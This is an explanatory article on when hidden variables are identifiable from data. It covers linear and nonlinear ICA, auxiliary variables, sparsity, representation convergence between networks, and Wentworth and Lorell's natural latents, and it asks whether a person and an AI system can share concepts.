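# Latent variable identifiability and whether different minds share concepts

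## Why the same data can be explained by different hidden variables

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain data but that nobody observes directly. Psychologists, for example, explain test scores by abilities they cannot measure directly. Latent variables are identifiable when the data, together with some stated assumptions, leave only one possible answer about what they are. Identifiability matters for judging whether two minds, such as a person and an AI system, have the same concept.

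Suppose a person and an AI system forecast the readings of the same weather stations equally well. The person thinks in terms of warm and cold fronts, but the AI might not have the concept of a front. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, describe the general case, in which two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about everything they both observe but may use completely different variables to make them. They connect this to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who popularised the point that two theories can agree on all possible evidence and still have radically different internal structures. More evidence cannot decide between such theories.

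For a given kind of model, statisticians can work out exactly which choices of hidden variables explain the data equally well, and which assumptions would leave only one.

### The basic terms

*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a cocktail party where two people talk in a room with two microphones. The microphone signals, X1 and X2, are the observables, the quantities that any listener can measure. The two voices, S1 and S2, are the latent variables, or latents. The mixing function f turns latents into observables, X = f(S). Here, it describes how the voices combine into the recordings, which depends on the positions of the speakers and microphones and the acoustics of the room. A generative model is a probability distribution over latents and observables together. It implies a distribution over the observables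 alone, which is the only part that anyone can check against data.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a model as identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions over the observables. Its example of a model that is not identifiable is a simulated coin. A program draws a hidden number from a Gaussian (the bell-shaped distribution) and reports heads if the number is above zero. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives heads about 84% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. Even infinitely many tosses would not be enough to tell these settings apart. The problem is in the model, so a better estimation method would not help.

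Strict identifiability is usually too strong a requirement. If Alice measures temperature in Celsius and Bob in Fahrenheit, nobody would conclude that they have different concepts of temperature. Statisticians therefore call latents identifiable up to a transformation when the data fix them except for some stated, harmless ambiguity. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) defines this formally in terms of a set of allowed transformations. The latents are identifiable up to that set if, whenever two models give the same distribution over the observables, the map from one model's latents to the other's belongs to the set. The set normally includes changes of units and reorderings, but not transformations that mix two latents, because mixing changes the concepts themselves.

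Real minds will rarely match exactly, so it helps to measure how close they come. There are two standard measures, both in bits. One is the entropy H(Y|X), the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. If Y is the roll of a fair four-sided die, its uncertainty is 2 bits. If X is whether the roll was odd or even, two equally likely outcomes remain once X is known, so H(Y|X) is 1 bit. H(Y|X) is zero when Y is a function of X.

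The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of P × log₂(P/Q). Suppose P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads three times in four. The divergence is ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25), or about 0.21 bits. This is the average extra surprise per toss for someone who expects the biased coin and gets the fair one. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.19 bits, so the measure is not symmetric. If two minds assign the same probabilities to all observations, the divergence between their predictions is zero.

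### When the mixing is linear

The simplest models assume that each observable is a weighted sum of the latents. Factor analysis, the method behind many psychological theories of ability and personality, makes this assumption, and statisticians encountered the identifiability problem in it decades ago.

Take two latents that are independent, so that knowing one tells us nothing about the other, and let each follow a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their joint density is

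p(S1, S2) = (1/2π) exp(−(S1² + S2²)/2).

The latents enter this formula only through S1² + S2², the squared distance from the origin. A plot of many draws is a round cloud, and turning a round cloud about its centre leaves it as it was. So for any angle θ, the rotated variables

T1 = S1 cos θ − S2 sin θ
T2 = S1 sin θ + S2 cos θ

are also two independent standard Gaussians. If Alice uses S1 and S2, Bob can use T1 and T2 and build the reverse rotation into his mixing function. Every prediction about the observables comes out the same.

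Suppose Alice explains school test results by verbal ability and numerical ability, and Bob rotates her two axes by 45 degrees. His first latent is the sum of Alice's two, which is something like general ability, and his second is the difference between them, which measures how much better a student is at one kind of task than the other (both are divided by √2). Alice describes a student who is one unit above average in both abilities as (1, 1), while Bob describes the same student as (1.41, 0). Both descriptions fit every test score equally well, so the scores give no reason to prefer either.

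Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. A Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its means and covariances (which measure how pairs of variables move together). Ten observables have 55 distinct variances and covariances, which give too few equations to determine the 100 weights of a mixing function from ten latents to ten observables.

This ambiguity can be resolved if the latents are not Gaussian. Suppose S1 and S2 are uniform over the same interval, so that the plot fills a square. A turn of 45 degrees stands the square on one corner. When T1 has its largest possible value, T2 must then be exactly in the middle of its range. T1 and T2 are therefore not independent, so a mind that explains the data by independent latents cannot use them.

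Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof that this works in general for latents with smooth densities, and with two latents it takes only a few lines. Scale all the latents to have variance 1. Since independent latents are also uncorrelated, the only linear maps left between Alice's pair and Bob's are rotations, perhaps with a change of sign. Write g1 and g2 for the logarithms of the densities of S1 and S2. If T1 and T2 are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a function of T1 plus a function of T2, so its mixed second derivative is zero. Working out that derivative gives

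sin θ cos θ × [g1″(S1) − g2″(S2)] = 0

for all values of S1 and S2. One way to satisfy this is for θ to be a multiple of 90 degrees, which merely swaps the latents or flips their signs. Otherwise g1″(S1) must equal g2″(S2) whatever values the two latents take, which is possible only if both are constant. A log-density with a constant second derivative is a Gaussian. So the freedom to rotate exists only when both latents are Gaussian.

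The central result of linear independent component analysis (ICA) is that the data determine the latents up to order and scale if the mixing is linear and invertible and at most one of the independent latents is Gaussian. Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich proved the underlying theorem in the 1950s, and Pierre Comon made it widely known in signal processing in 1994. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, adds that an arbitrary shift also remains undetermined, and stresses that no better proof could remove the Gaussian exception. Forré also shows that the result still holds when the measurements contain Gaussian noise, as long as no latent contains a Gaussian part that could be mistaken for noise and no latent's effect on the observables is a linear combination of the others' effects.

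If Alice and Bob both use independent, non-Gaussian latents and linear mixing, and they predict the same data, then they have the same concepts apart from names and units. These assumptions are restrictive, though. The position of a cup does not enter the pixels of a photograph as a weighted sum, and neither do most of the things people have words for.

### When the mixing is nonlinear

Now suppose the mixing function can be any smooth, invertible function, and the latents are again two independent standard Gaussians. We can rotate each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, say 90 degrees times the distance. The point (1, 0) turns by 90 degrees to (0, 1), (2, 0) turns by 180 degrees to (−2, 0), and (3, 0) turns by 270 degrees to (0, −3).

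Every point stays on its own circle around the origin. The Gaussian density is constant on each circle, and rotating the circles by different amounts doesn't stretch or squeeze any area. The distribution is therefore unchanged, and the new coordinates T1 and T2 are again independent standard Gaussians. But they scramble the old ones in a way that no change of units could. As S1 goes from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 with S2 held at zero, T1 goes from 0 to −2 to 0 to 4. A point's distance from the origin determines how far to turn it back, so Bob can easily undo the map, apply Alice's mixing function, and make predictions identical to hers.

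Buchholz and colleagues credit this kind of construction to Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen, who showed in 1999 that nonlinear ICA has a vast number of solutions. They also describe a local version for uniform latents, in which the rotation shrinks to zero at the edge of a small disc. Alice's and Bob's latents are then identical everywhere outside the disc but different inside it. With no limit on the mixing function, someone comparing concepts by checking examples could therefore find perfect agreement on every example outside the disc and still learn nothing about the cases inside it.

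Non-Gaussian latents have the same problem, because any latent with a continuous distribution can be converted into a Gaussian one. Each value is replaced by its percentile, and the percentile by the value a standard Gaussian has there. Doing this to each latent separately keeps them independent. One can then rotate the latents and convert back, a procedure Gresele and colleagues describe explicitly. Suppose Alice's latents are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and she describes a situation as (0.84, 0.84). In Gaussian terms this is about (1, 1). A 45-degree rotation takes it to (1.41, 0), and converting back gives Bob's description, (0.92, 0.50). Like Alice's latents, Bob's are uniform and independent, but each of his mixes both of hers. This is why Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, say that non-Gaussianity,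 which solved the linear problem, gives no new information when the mixing is nonlinear.

Independence alone does not determine the latents, as an even older construction, published by Darmois in 1952, shows. Suppose the data are people's heights and weights. Let the first latent be height and the second be a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height the percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100, so the two latents are independent, and together they determine the person's exact weight. We could also start from weight and use the height percentile among people of that weight. In both pairs, the latents are independent and reproduce the data perfectly. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti note that the construction works just as well after an initial transformation of the data, so almost anything could count as an independent latent. Gresele and colleagues observe that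 it produces independent latents even when the variables that really generated the data were not independent. Finding a set of independent factors is therefore no evidence that the world contains them.

Machine learning researchers met the same obstacle in work on disentanglement, which tries to train a network so that each of its latents tracks one factor in the data, such as the shape or position of an object in an image. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that for any two or more independent latents with a density, infinitely many invertible transformations leave their distribution unchanged while making every new latent depend on every old one. A method that uses only the observables cannot distinguish the original latents from the transformed ones, so if it disentangles one set,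 it must entangle the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the same researchers, adds that infinite data would not change this.

The theorem is about arbitrary data, and real data may have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. To see how much this helps in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets whose true factors they knew. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without the true labels. So a network may well learn human-like latents, but someone who has only the unlabelled data will have trouble knowing whether it did.

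### Recovering the true variables and translating between minds

So far "the same concept" has had two meanings. It can mean that a mind can recover the variables that generated the data, or that Alice can compute her variables from Bob's, whether or not either of them has the true ones.

With the distance-dependent rotation, anyone who knows both of Bob's latents can undo the rotation and compute both of Alice's, so each whole model can be translated perfectly into the other. But at most one of the models has the variables that generated the data, and we can't tell which from the data. The concepts also can't be translated one at a time, because no single latent of Bob's is enough to work out S1.

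Research on nonlinear ICA is mostly about recovering the true variables. Its positive results rely on added assumptions, for instance that an auxiliary variable, such as a time stamp or a label, changes how the latents are distributed. Wentworth and Lorell instead look for conditions under which Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, and they call latents that meet these conditions natural latents. If both minds recover the true variables up to order and scale, each can translate the other's. But two minds can also translate each other's variables without having recovered the true ones. If both think in terms of height and weight-for-height percentile, they will understand each other perfectly, even if genes and diet actually shaped the bodies they measured.

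## Choosing assumptions that make hidden variables recoverable

Independence alone does not uniquely determine the latents, so recovering them requires a further assumption. Researchers have mostly relied on an extra observed variable that changes the latents, restrictions on the mixing function, or experiments that act on the latents directly.

### Adding an auxiliary variable

Hyvärinen and colleagues suggest many candidates for the auxiliary variable, u, such as the time of a measurement, the previous measurement in a series, a class label, or the sound that accompanies an image. In their model the latents are independent of one another for any given value of u, so that

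log p(S1, …, Sn | u) = q1(S1, u) + … + qn(Sn, u),

where each q is the log-density of one latent. The mixing function f can be any smooth function with a smooth inverse.

An example with linear mixing shows why this helps. Suppose the data come from two time segments. In segment one, S1 and S2 are independent Gaussians with variance 1. In segment two, the variance of S1 rises to 4 while the variance of S2 stays at 1. Alice uses these latents, while Bob rotates them by 45 degrees. The covariance of Bob's latents is half the difference between the variances of Alice's. In segment one that is zero, so his latents are independent too. In segment two it is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so his latents are correlated, which violates his model's assumption of independence. For a rotation by any angle θ, the covariance in segment two is 3 sin θ cos θ, which is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees. If both variances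 had risen to 4, Bob's latents would have stayed independent, and the second segment would not have ruled out his model.

However, we cannot test the independence assumption with only two segments, because for any two covariance matrices, some linear map makes the latents uncorrelated in both segments. If the assumption is wrong, usually no linear map can do this for three or more segments, so extra segments serve as a check.

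Nonlinear mixing requires more segments. Suppose Alice's latents S1 and S2 are smooth functions of Bob's latents T1 and T2, and both pairs are independent in every segment. As in the linear proof, the mixed second derivative of Bob's log-density must be zero. In terms of Alice's latents, this means

a1 q1″(S1, u) + a2 q2″(S2, u) + b1 q1′(S1, u) + b2 q2′(S2, u) = c.

Here a1 is the product of the derivatives of S1 with respect to T1 and T2, b1 is the mixed second derivative of S1, and a2 and b2 are the same for S2. The term c comes from how the change of variables stretches space. None of these five quantities depends on u. Subtracting one segment's equation from the others removes c, so five segments give four equations in four unknowns. If the segments differ in enough ways for the equations to be independent, all four unknowns are zero, and each of Alice's latents depends on only one of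 Bob's. For a linear map, b1, b2 and c are zero, which is why two segments were enough.

With n latents, the condition requires 2n + 1 suitably different values of u. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that the latents are then identifiable up to their order and a separate invertible transformation of each one. These transformations may be nonlinear, as when Alice measures sound in watts and Bob in decibels.

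The latents' distributions also have to change in varied ways. If the latents are Gaussian with mean zero and only their variances change, as in the example, the condition fails however many segments there are. The theory then guarantees recovery of only the squares of the latents, up to a linear mixture that linear ICA may be able to separate. We also can't simply choose a function of the observables as u. If X1 = S1 + S2 and u = X1, then S1 = u − S2, so the latents are no longer independent given u.

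To find the latents in practice, Hyvärinen and colleagues train a classifier. They collect real pairs (X, u) and make false ones by shuffling the values of u among the observations, and a neural network learns to tell the two apart. With unlimited data, the best classifier computes log p(X|u) − log p(X). Rewriting both densities in terms of the latents adds the same stretching term to each. These terms cancel, leaving

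q1(S1, u) + … + qn(Sn, u) − log p(S).

The network's output must have the form ψ1(h1(X), u) + … + ψn(hn(X), u), so that each learned feature h combines with u separately. If the features together form an invertible function of X, the derivative argument above applies, and each feature must be a function of a single latent.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem et al., 2019) applies the same idea to a variational autoencoder, which trains one network to infer latents from an observation and another to rebuild the observation from them, while keeping the latents close to a chosen distribution. That distribution is usually a round Gaussian, which stays the same under any rotation of the latents. Khemakhem and colleagues instead let the distribution of each latent depend on u. In a simulation with ten latents, 40 observables and 40 segments of 4,000 samples each, their model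 recovered the original signals much better than three standard variants.

*ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) later relaxed the independence requirement. In its model, the latents may depend on one another in any fixed way, as long as u acts on each of them separately.

### Restricting the mixing function

Sometimes no suitable auxiliary variable is available. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, instead assume that the mixing is sparse, meaning that each observable depends on only some of the latents. For example, if one test draws only on verbal ability and another only on numerical ability, Alice's model has two links from latents to tests. After Bob's 45-degree rotation, both tests depend on both latents, which makes four links. Choosing the model with the fewest links therefore selects Alice's, even if both abilities are Gaussian.

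Zheng and colleagues prove that, under some further technical conditions, this rule recovers the latents up to order and a separate transformation of each. For every latent, some group of observables must have only that latent in common. Lighting that affects every pixel of a photograph breaks this condition, because every group of pixels has the lighting in common, so no group can have only another factor in common. The main theorem also needs as many observables as latents, whereas a photograph usually has far more pixels than factors behind it.

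A wrong assumption of sparsity may be undetectable from the data. Suppose Bob is right that students differ in general ability and in the balance between verbal and numerical skill. Alice's model would still fit the scores as well as his with fewer links, so the rule would select the wrong model.

*Mechanistic Independence for Identifiable Disentanglement* (ICLR 2026) brings together several restrictions of this kind. For example, different factors might affect separate sets of pixels, or their effects might add up. Because these conditions concern how the factors act, the factors can be statistically dependent, as desks and computers are in photographs of offices. However, the guarantee is coarser, because it recovers groups of latents, such as the properties of one object, but leaves the latents within each group mixed.

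### Intervening on the latents

Researchers in causal representation learning use data from before and after an intervention, an action that changes a latent. Suppose an experimenter can change a greenhouse's temperature and humidity one at a time. Comparing sensor readings before and after each change helps separate the two latents, even if they are normally correlated.

If one switch controls both the heater and the humidifier, the interventions show only their joint effect. They can identify the greenhouse's climate as a unit, but not how to divide it into variables. The data may then determine a causal model only at this coarser level. To get a finer model, the experimenter has to act on the latents one at a time, which is difficult when nobody knows yet what they are.

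### Agreement between training runs

Real networks meet none of these conditions exactly, so measuring how close they come is useful. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties. Statistical identifiability means that repeated training runs produce the same representation up to a simple transformation, where a representation is the set of numbers a network computes internally for each input. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches the factors that generated the data. Two minds that both use height and weight-for-height percentile may match each other without matching those factors.

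Nelson and colleagues prove a version of statistical identifiability that allows for some error. Suppose two networks compute the same outputs, and their later layers change small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L. Then some combination of rotation, reflection and shift aligns their internal representations, with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²).

To measure agreement in practice, they compared pairs of separately trained models, including two runs of the language model Pythia-160M and two of the image classifier ResNet-18. They aligned each pair's representations in four ways and measured the average distance that remained, as a share of the representation's diameter.

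| Alignment allowed | Pythia-160M | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the variables | 0.219 | 0.382 |
| Linear ICA | 0.202 | 0.312 |
| Best rotation | 0.150 | 0.206 |
| Best linear map | 0.131 | 0.175 |

The runs match much better on the overall space than on its individual variables. Linear ICA, which needs no matched examples from the other network, closes 25% of the gap between reordering and rotation for Pythia and 40% for ResNet.

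Nelson and colleagues tried to recover true factors by applying ICA to ordinary autoencoders trained on four image data sets whose factors were known. One of their scores measures how far each learned latent encodes a single true factor, where 1 is perfect. ICA raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65, while the best of three specialised methods reached 0.59. But on the only data set of real photographs, the score rose only from 0.42 to 0.44. The researchers also used the true factors to choose the training settings, which is impossible with unlabelled data.

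### When LeJEPA recovers the latents

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) works out when one training method, LeJEPA, recovers the hidden variables. LeJEPA trains a network on pairs of related observations, such as successive frames of a video. It pulls each pair's representations together while keeping the distribution of all representations a round Gaussian, so that they cannot collapse to a single point.

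Suppose the true latents are independent standard Gaussians, and each changes between frames according to

S′ = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) × noise,

where the noise is also standard Gaussian and ρ is between 0 and 1. Any feature computed from the latents has a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. From one frame to the next, the linear part has correlation ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, a purely linear feature has correlation 0.9. One with half its variance in the quadratic part has only 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.855. Pulling pairs together therefore favours linear features, and the best possible representation is the true latents up to a rotation or reflection.

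LeJEPA can therefore undo the distance-dependent rotation that nonlinear ICA could not. This rotation turns points at slightly different distances from the centre by different angles, so it tends to move nearby points further apart. Klindt and colleagues confirmed in simulations that LeJEPA reverses a scramble of this type.

They also proved a converse result, that among worlds with independent latents, additive noise and a distribution that stays constant over time, only Gaussian latents guarantee recovery up to a linear map. This is consistent with the Gaussian exception in linear ICA, because LeJEPA still leaves the rotation unknown.

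An experiment with a simulated robot arm shows how recovery can suffer when the assumptions are wrong. The latents were the angles of the arm's two joints, and the network saw only images. When the researchers drew the angles from a Gaussian, a linear function of the angles explained up to 95% of the variance in the learned representation. When the angles came from an arm carrying out a task, the figure never exceeded 50%. The task data broke several assumptions at once, so non-Gaussian angles may not be the only cause of the drop. But in a separate test that varied only the shape of the latents' distribution, recovery was also best for Gaussians.

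The researchers could see the failure because the simulator supplied the true angles. Their formula bounds the recovery error using the training loss, but it assumes Gaussian latents, so a low loss on real data doesn't guarantee accurate recovery.

The leftover rotation matters when latents are used one at a time. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, give the example of a robot that has to slide a cup while keeping a nearby knife still. If one learned latent mixes the two positions, changing it may move both objects. DSReg searches for the rotation of LeJEPA's representation that gives the sparsest links between latents and observables. They prove that exactly minimising the number of links recovers each latent up to order and sign, as long as no two latents affect exactly the same observables and their effects do not cancel out. A latent such as lighting can still affect every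 pixel. In simulations, recovery was nearly perfect even when two latents differed in only one of the observables they affected. When two latents affected exactly the same observables, DSReg found the space the pair spanned but could not separate them. All the tests used simulated or rendered data.

### Convergence between different networks

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from images and another from text. As evidence, they reported that the more capable a language model is, the more its representations of captions resemble vision models' representations of the matching images.

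*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two flaws in the usual similarity measurements. Representations with many dimensions can score as similar even when they are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, which favours deeper models because more layers give more chances of a lucky match. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions, repeated the whole procedure, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data usually gave.

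They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between a language model's capability and its match with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 under a standard measure that compares the similarities between all items. It stayed near 0.85 under a measure based only on whether an item has the same ten nearest neighbours in both models. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

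You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes both the scale and whether distances count. On the same 204 pairs, they compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. Every pair of models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size. The researchers take this as evidence of global convergence. But a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. This may help explain why their measure correlates at 0.968 with the nearest-neighbour measure. When they also required distances to agree, the scores dropped and the trend with model size flattened, so both groups find that distances converge much less.

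In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang also prove convergence for deep linear networks, a simple kind whose layers only multiply their inputs by matrices, placed between two fixed matrices. If two such networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates a network using small random batches of data, every layer of one ends up with the same representation as every layer of the other, up to a rotation. This holds even if the networks differ in width, depth and training data. Most solutions that fit the data perfectly do not have this property, so the convergence comes from the training method. Ziyin and Chuang identify at least six ways it can fail, including training on unrelated data and computing each update from the full data set, which removes the randomness.

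Even perfect agreement in geometry would not show that two minds have the same concepts. Bob's 45-degree rotation preserves every distance between students, so he and Alice would get a perfect score on all these measures, although neither of his latents matches either of hers. If Bob instead used Alice's latents but put one on a logarithmic scale, they would share concepts despite having different distances between students. Evidence for shared variables has to come from matching latents one to one, and training runs agreed less when compared that way. Convergence in geometry is therefore only indirect support for the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that a wide range of minds will learn roughly the same high-level concepts.

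### How much data recovery takes

Most of these theorems assume unlimited data and perfect training. For the classifier method with an auxiliary variable, Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derives a required sample size proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ),

where d is the number of latents, ε the acceptable error, δ the acceptable probability of failure, and Δ a measure of how strongly the auxiliary variable changes the latents. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and halving Δ doubles the amount needed.

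Jiang's simulations matched the predictions for d and Δ but not for the error. In theory, doubling the data should cut the error by about 29%. In the configuration Jiang presents as progress, doubling the data cut it by about 0.1%. Jiang attributes the gap to neural network training, which falls short of the ideal optimisation the theory assumes.

Klindt and colleagues had a similar problem with LeJEPA but fixed it by training with larger batches. With 4,096 latents, a linear readout of the representation explained only 66% of the variance in the true latents when batches had 256 examples, but 99.9% when they had 1,024.

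## Testing whether another model must contain a given concept

John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis in 2021 as three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains nearly everything about the system that matters far away from it. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third is that a wide range of minds will learn roughly the same ones. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but after a short time its energy, volume and number of molecules are about all that anyone can use to predict its behaviour. This should be as true for an alien as for a human, because collisions between the molecules wipe out the rest of the information.

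Human history gives some reason to doubt that another mind must share a given concept. Traditional navigators in the Pacific travel between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the third island was a refuge for emergencies, although it may not exist. The navigators, in turn, had great difficulty with maps drawn from above. Concepts such as justice may also depend on human instincts, so a mind with a different history might have no use for them.

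Wentworth replies that minds need not all use the same abstractions, since people who have never seen snow may have no concept of it. He claims that natural abstractions are distinct enough that two minds with an intuitive concept of snow won't have slightly different versions of it. This hypothesis is weaker because it allows minds to have few concepts in common.

Wentworth and Lorell ask a narrower question about Alice and Bob. The guarantee has to hold whatever latent Bob uses, so the answer does not depend on what minds tend to learn.

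### The two conditions

The test starts with two observables, X1 and X2. Alice and Bob both treat them as separate quantities and make the same predictions about them. In a container of gas, X1 and X2 could be the detailed states of the molecules in two small regions some distance apart.

Alice then checks mediation, the condition that X1 and X2 are independent once her latent is known. Temperature approximately satisfies this condition. Once the temperature is known, the exact motion of the molecules in one region provides almost no information about the motion of those in the other.

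Finally, she checks redundancy, or whether she can work out her latent from X1 alone and from X2 alone. Temperature passes again, because either region contains enough molecules to estimate it very precisely. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

Many latents satisfy only one of the two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Someone can tell the colour of a bicycle from any small patch of its frame in a photograph, so the colour is redundant across patches. But the patches may also share the same lighting, and then colour alone does not mediate between them. A complete record of X1 mediates between X1 and X2, but nobody could reconstruct it from X2.

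Bob's latent only has to satisfy mediation. This is a weak requirement, because a model that leaves some connection between X1 and X2 unexplained is incomplete.

### Why Bob's latent determines Alice's

Let A be Alice's latent and B be Bob's, and suppose first that the conditions hold exactly. Redundancy means that Alice can compute A as either f1(X1) or f2(X2), and the two always agree. Mediation means that X1 and X2 are independent given B, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are also independent given B. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. A therefore has a single value for each value of B, so it is a function of B.

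Real latents satisfy the conditions only approximately, so the proof also has to keep track of errors. The mutual information I(X1; X2) is the average number of bits that one observable reveals about the other, and I(X1; X2 | B) is the number it still reveals to someone who knows B. This second quantity is Bob's mediation error. Alice's redundancy errors are the entropies H(A|X1) and H(A|X2). The result is

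H(A|B) ≤ I(X1; X2 | B) + H(A|X1) + H(A|X2).

To see why, we can split the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known into two parts. The first is the uncertainty that would remain after also learning X1, which is at most H(A|X1). The second is the information A and X1 share given B, I(A; X1 | B). This is at most the information A and X2 together give about X1, again given B. X2 contributes I(X1; X2 | B), and A can add at most the uncertainty about A that X2 leaves, H(A|X2). Adding these terms gives the bound. If neither redundancy error exceeds ε, Bob's latent determines Alice's to within the mediation error plus 2ε, which is how Wentworth and Lorell state the bound.

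No condition weaker than redundancy would give Alice the same guarantee. Bob could use X1 itself as his latent, because once X1 is known it no longer varies and so cannot depend on X2. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X1. Bob could also use X2, so her latent must be a function of X2 as well, which is what redundancy requires.

The guarantee can hold even for a trivial latent. For example, a latent that always equals 7 is a function of anything Bob might use. Wentworth and Lorell rule out such cases by assuming that Alice's latent mediates, so it must account for everything that connects X1 and X2. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same observables, each latent is a function of the other.

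If Bob has several latents, the theorem applies to them jointly. If two verbal tests are each long enough to measure verbal ability precisely, then verbal ability is a natural latent over the two tests, and Bob must be able to compute it. With his axes rotated by 45 degrees, neither of his two latents is verbal ability, but he can compute it by adding them and dividing by √2.

The theorem also gives no method for finding the function. A Western navigator who knows a boat's position could calculate the bearing of the imagined third island, but the anthropologists still misunderstood what the island was for.

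### A worked example with coins

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias. Any probability of heads between 0 and 1 seems equally likely to her. She flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are X1 and X2.

The coin's bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant, because Carol can compute it from the first batch with certainty and the second batch nearly always gives the same answer. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Since only one of the two redundancy errors is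 above zero, counting them separately halves the bound to 0.058 bits.

The median is not itself a natural latent, because the two batches have about 3.9 bits of mutual information and the median accounts for less than one of them. Carol could instead record which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the first batch's share of heads. This finer latent would reduce the mediation error from about 2.9 bits to about 1. But it would be harder to recover from one batch, raising the redundancy error to about 0.44 bits, because the batches could disagree at nine boundaries instead of one.

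### When there is nothing to find

An exact natural latent requires functions f1 and f2 such that f1(X1) always equals f2(X2), and X1 and X2 must be independent given that shared value. For example, if two strings of random bits always have the same first half and their second halves are unrelated, the shared half is the natural latent. Most pairs of observables have no such deterministic constraint.

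Two measures from information theory make this precise. Péter Gács and János Körner (1973) measured the entropy of the largest variable that can be computed with certainty from X1 alone and also from X2 alone. Aaron Wyner (1975) measured the least information about the observables that a latent must contain to mediate exactly between them. The Gács–Körner measure is never more than the mutual information, and Wyner's is never less. An exact natural latent exists only when all three quantities are equal.

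Suppose X1 is a fair coin flip and X2 is a copy of it. The mutual information, Wyner's measure and the Gács–Körner measure are all 1 bit. If the copy is wrong 10% of the time, the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits and Wyner's measure to 0.87, but the Gács–Körner measure falls to zero. This is because X1 = heads can now occur with either value of X2, so f2 must give the same answer for both values, which makes it constant. An error rate of 0.5% also reduces the Gács–Körner measure to zero, even though the mutual information is still 0.95 bits. Since almost all real measurements contain some noise, the theory is useful only because its theorems tolerate small errors.

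### Latents with randomness of their own

In the example with 10% errors, Wyner's best mediator is a hidden fair bit that X1 and X2 each copy with an error rate of about 5.3%. Even someone who sees both copies cannot be sure of the bit, because it contains randomness that X1 and X2 don't reveal.

A latent of this type can be a stochastic natural latent. It must approximately mediate between the observables, and once one observable is known, the other must add little information about the latent. A deterministic natural latent must also approximately mediate, but each observable alone must nearly determine its value. The theorem about Alice and Bob concerns deterministic latents because a stochastic latent of Alice's could include a private coin toss, whose outcome Bob's latent cannot determine. In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell had shown that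 deterministic natural latents are approximately unique.

The stricter definition might exclude many useful latents, though. The hidden message's errors total 0.34 bits, less than those of two deterministic latents that are always available. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen work out the errors of both in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. A latent that copies X1 mediates perfectly but has a redundancy error of H(X1|X2), here 0.47 bits. A constant is perfectly redundant but has a mediation error equal to the mutual information, here 0.53 bits.

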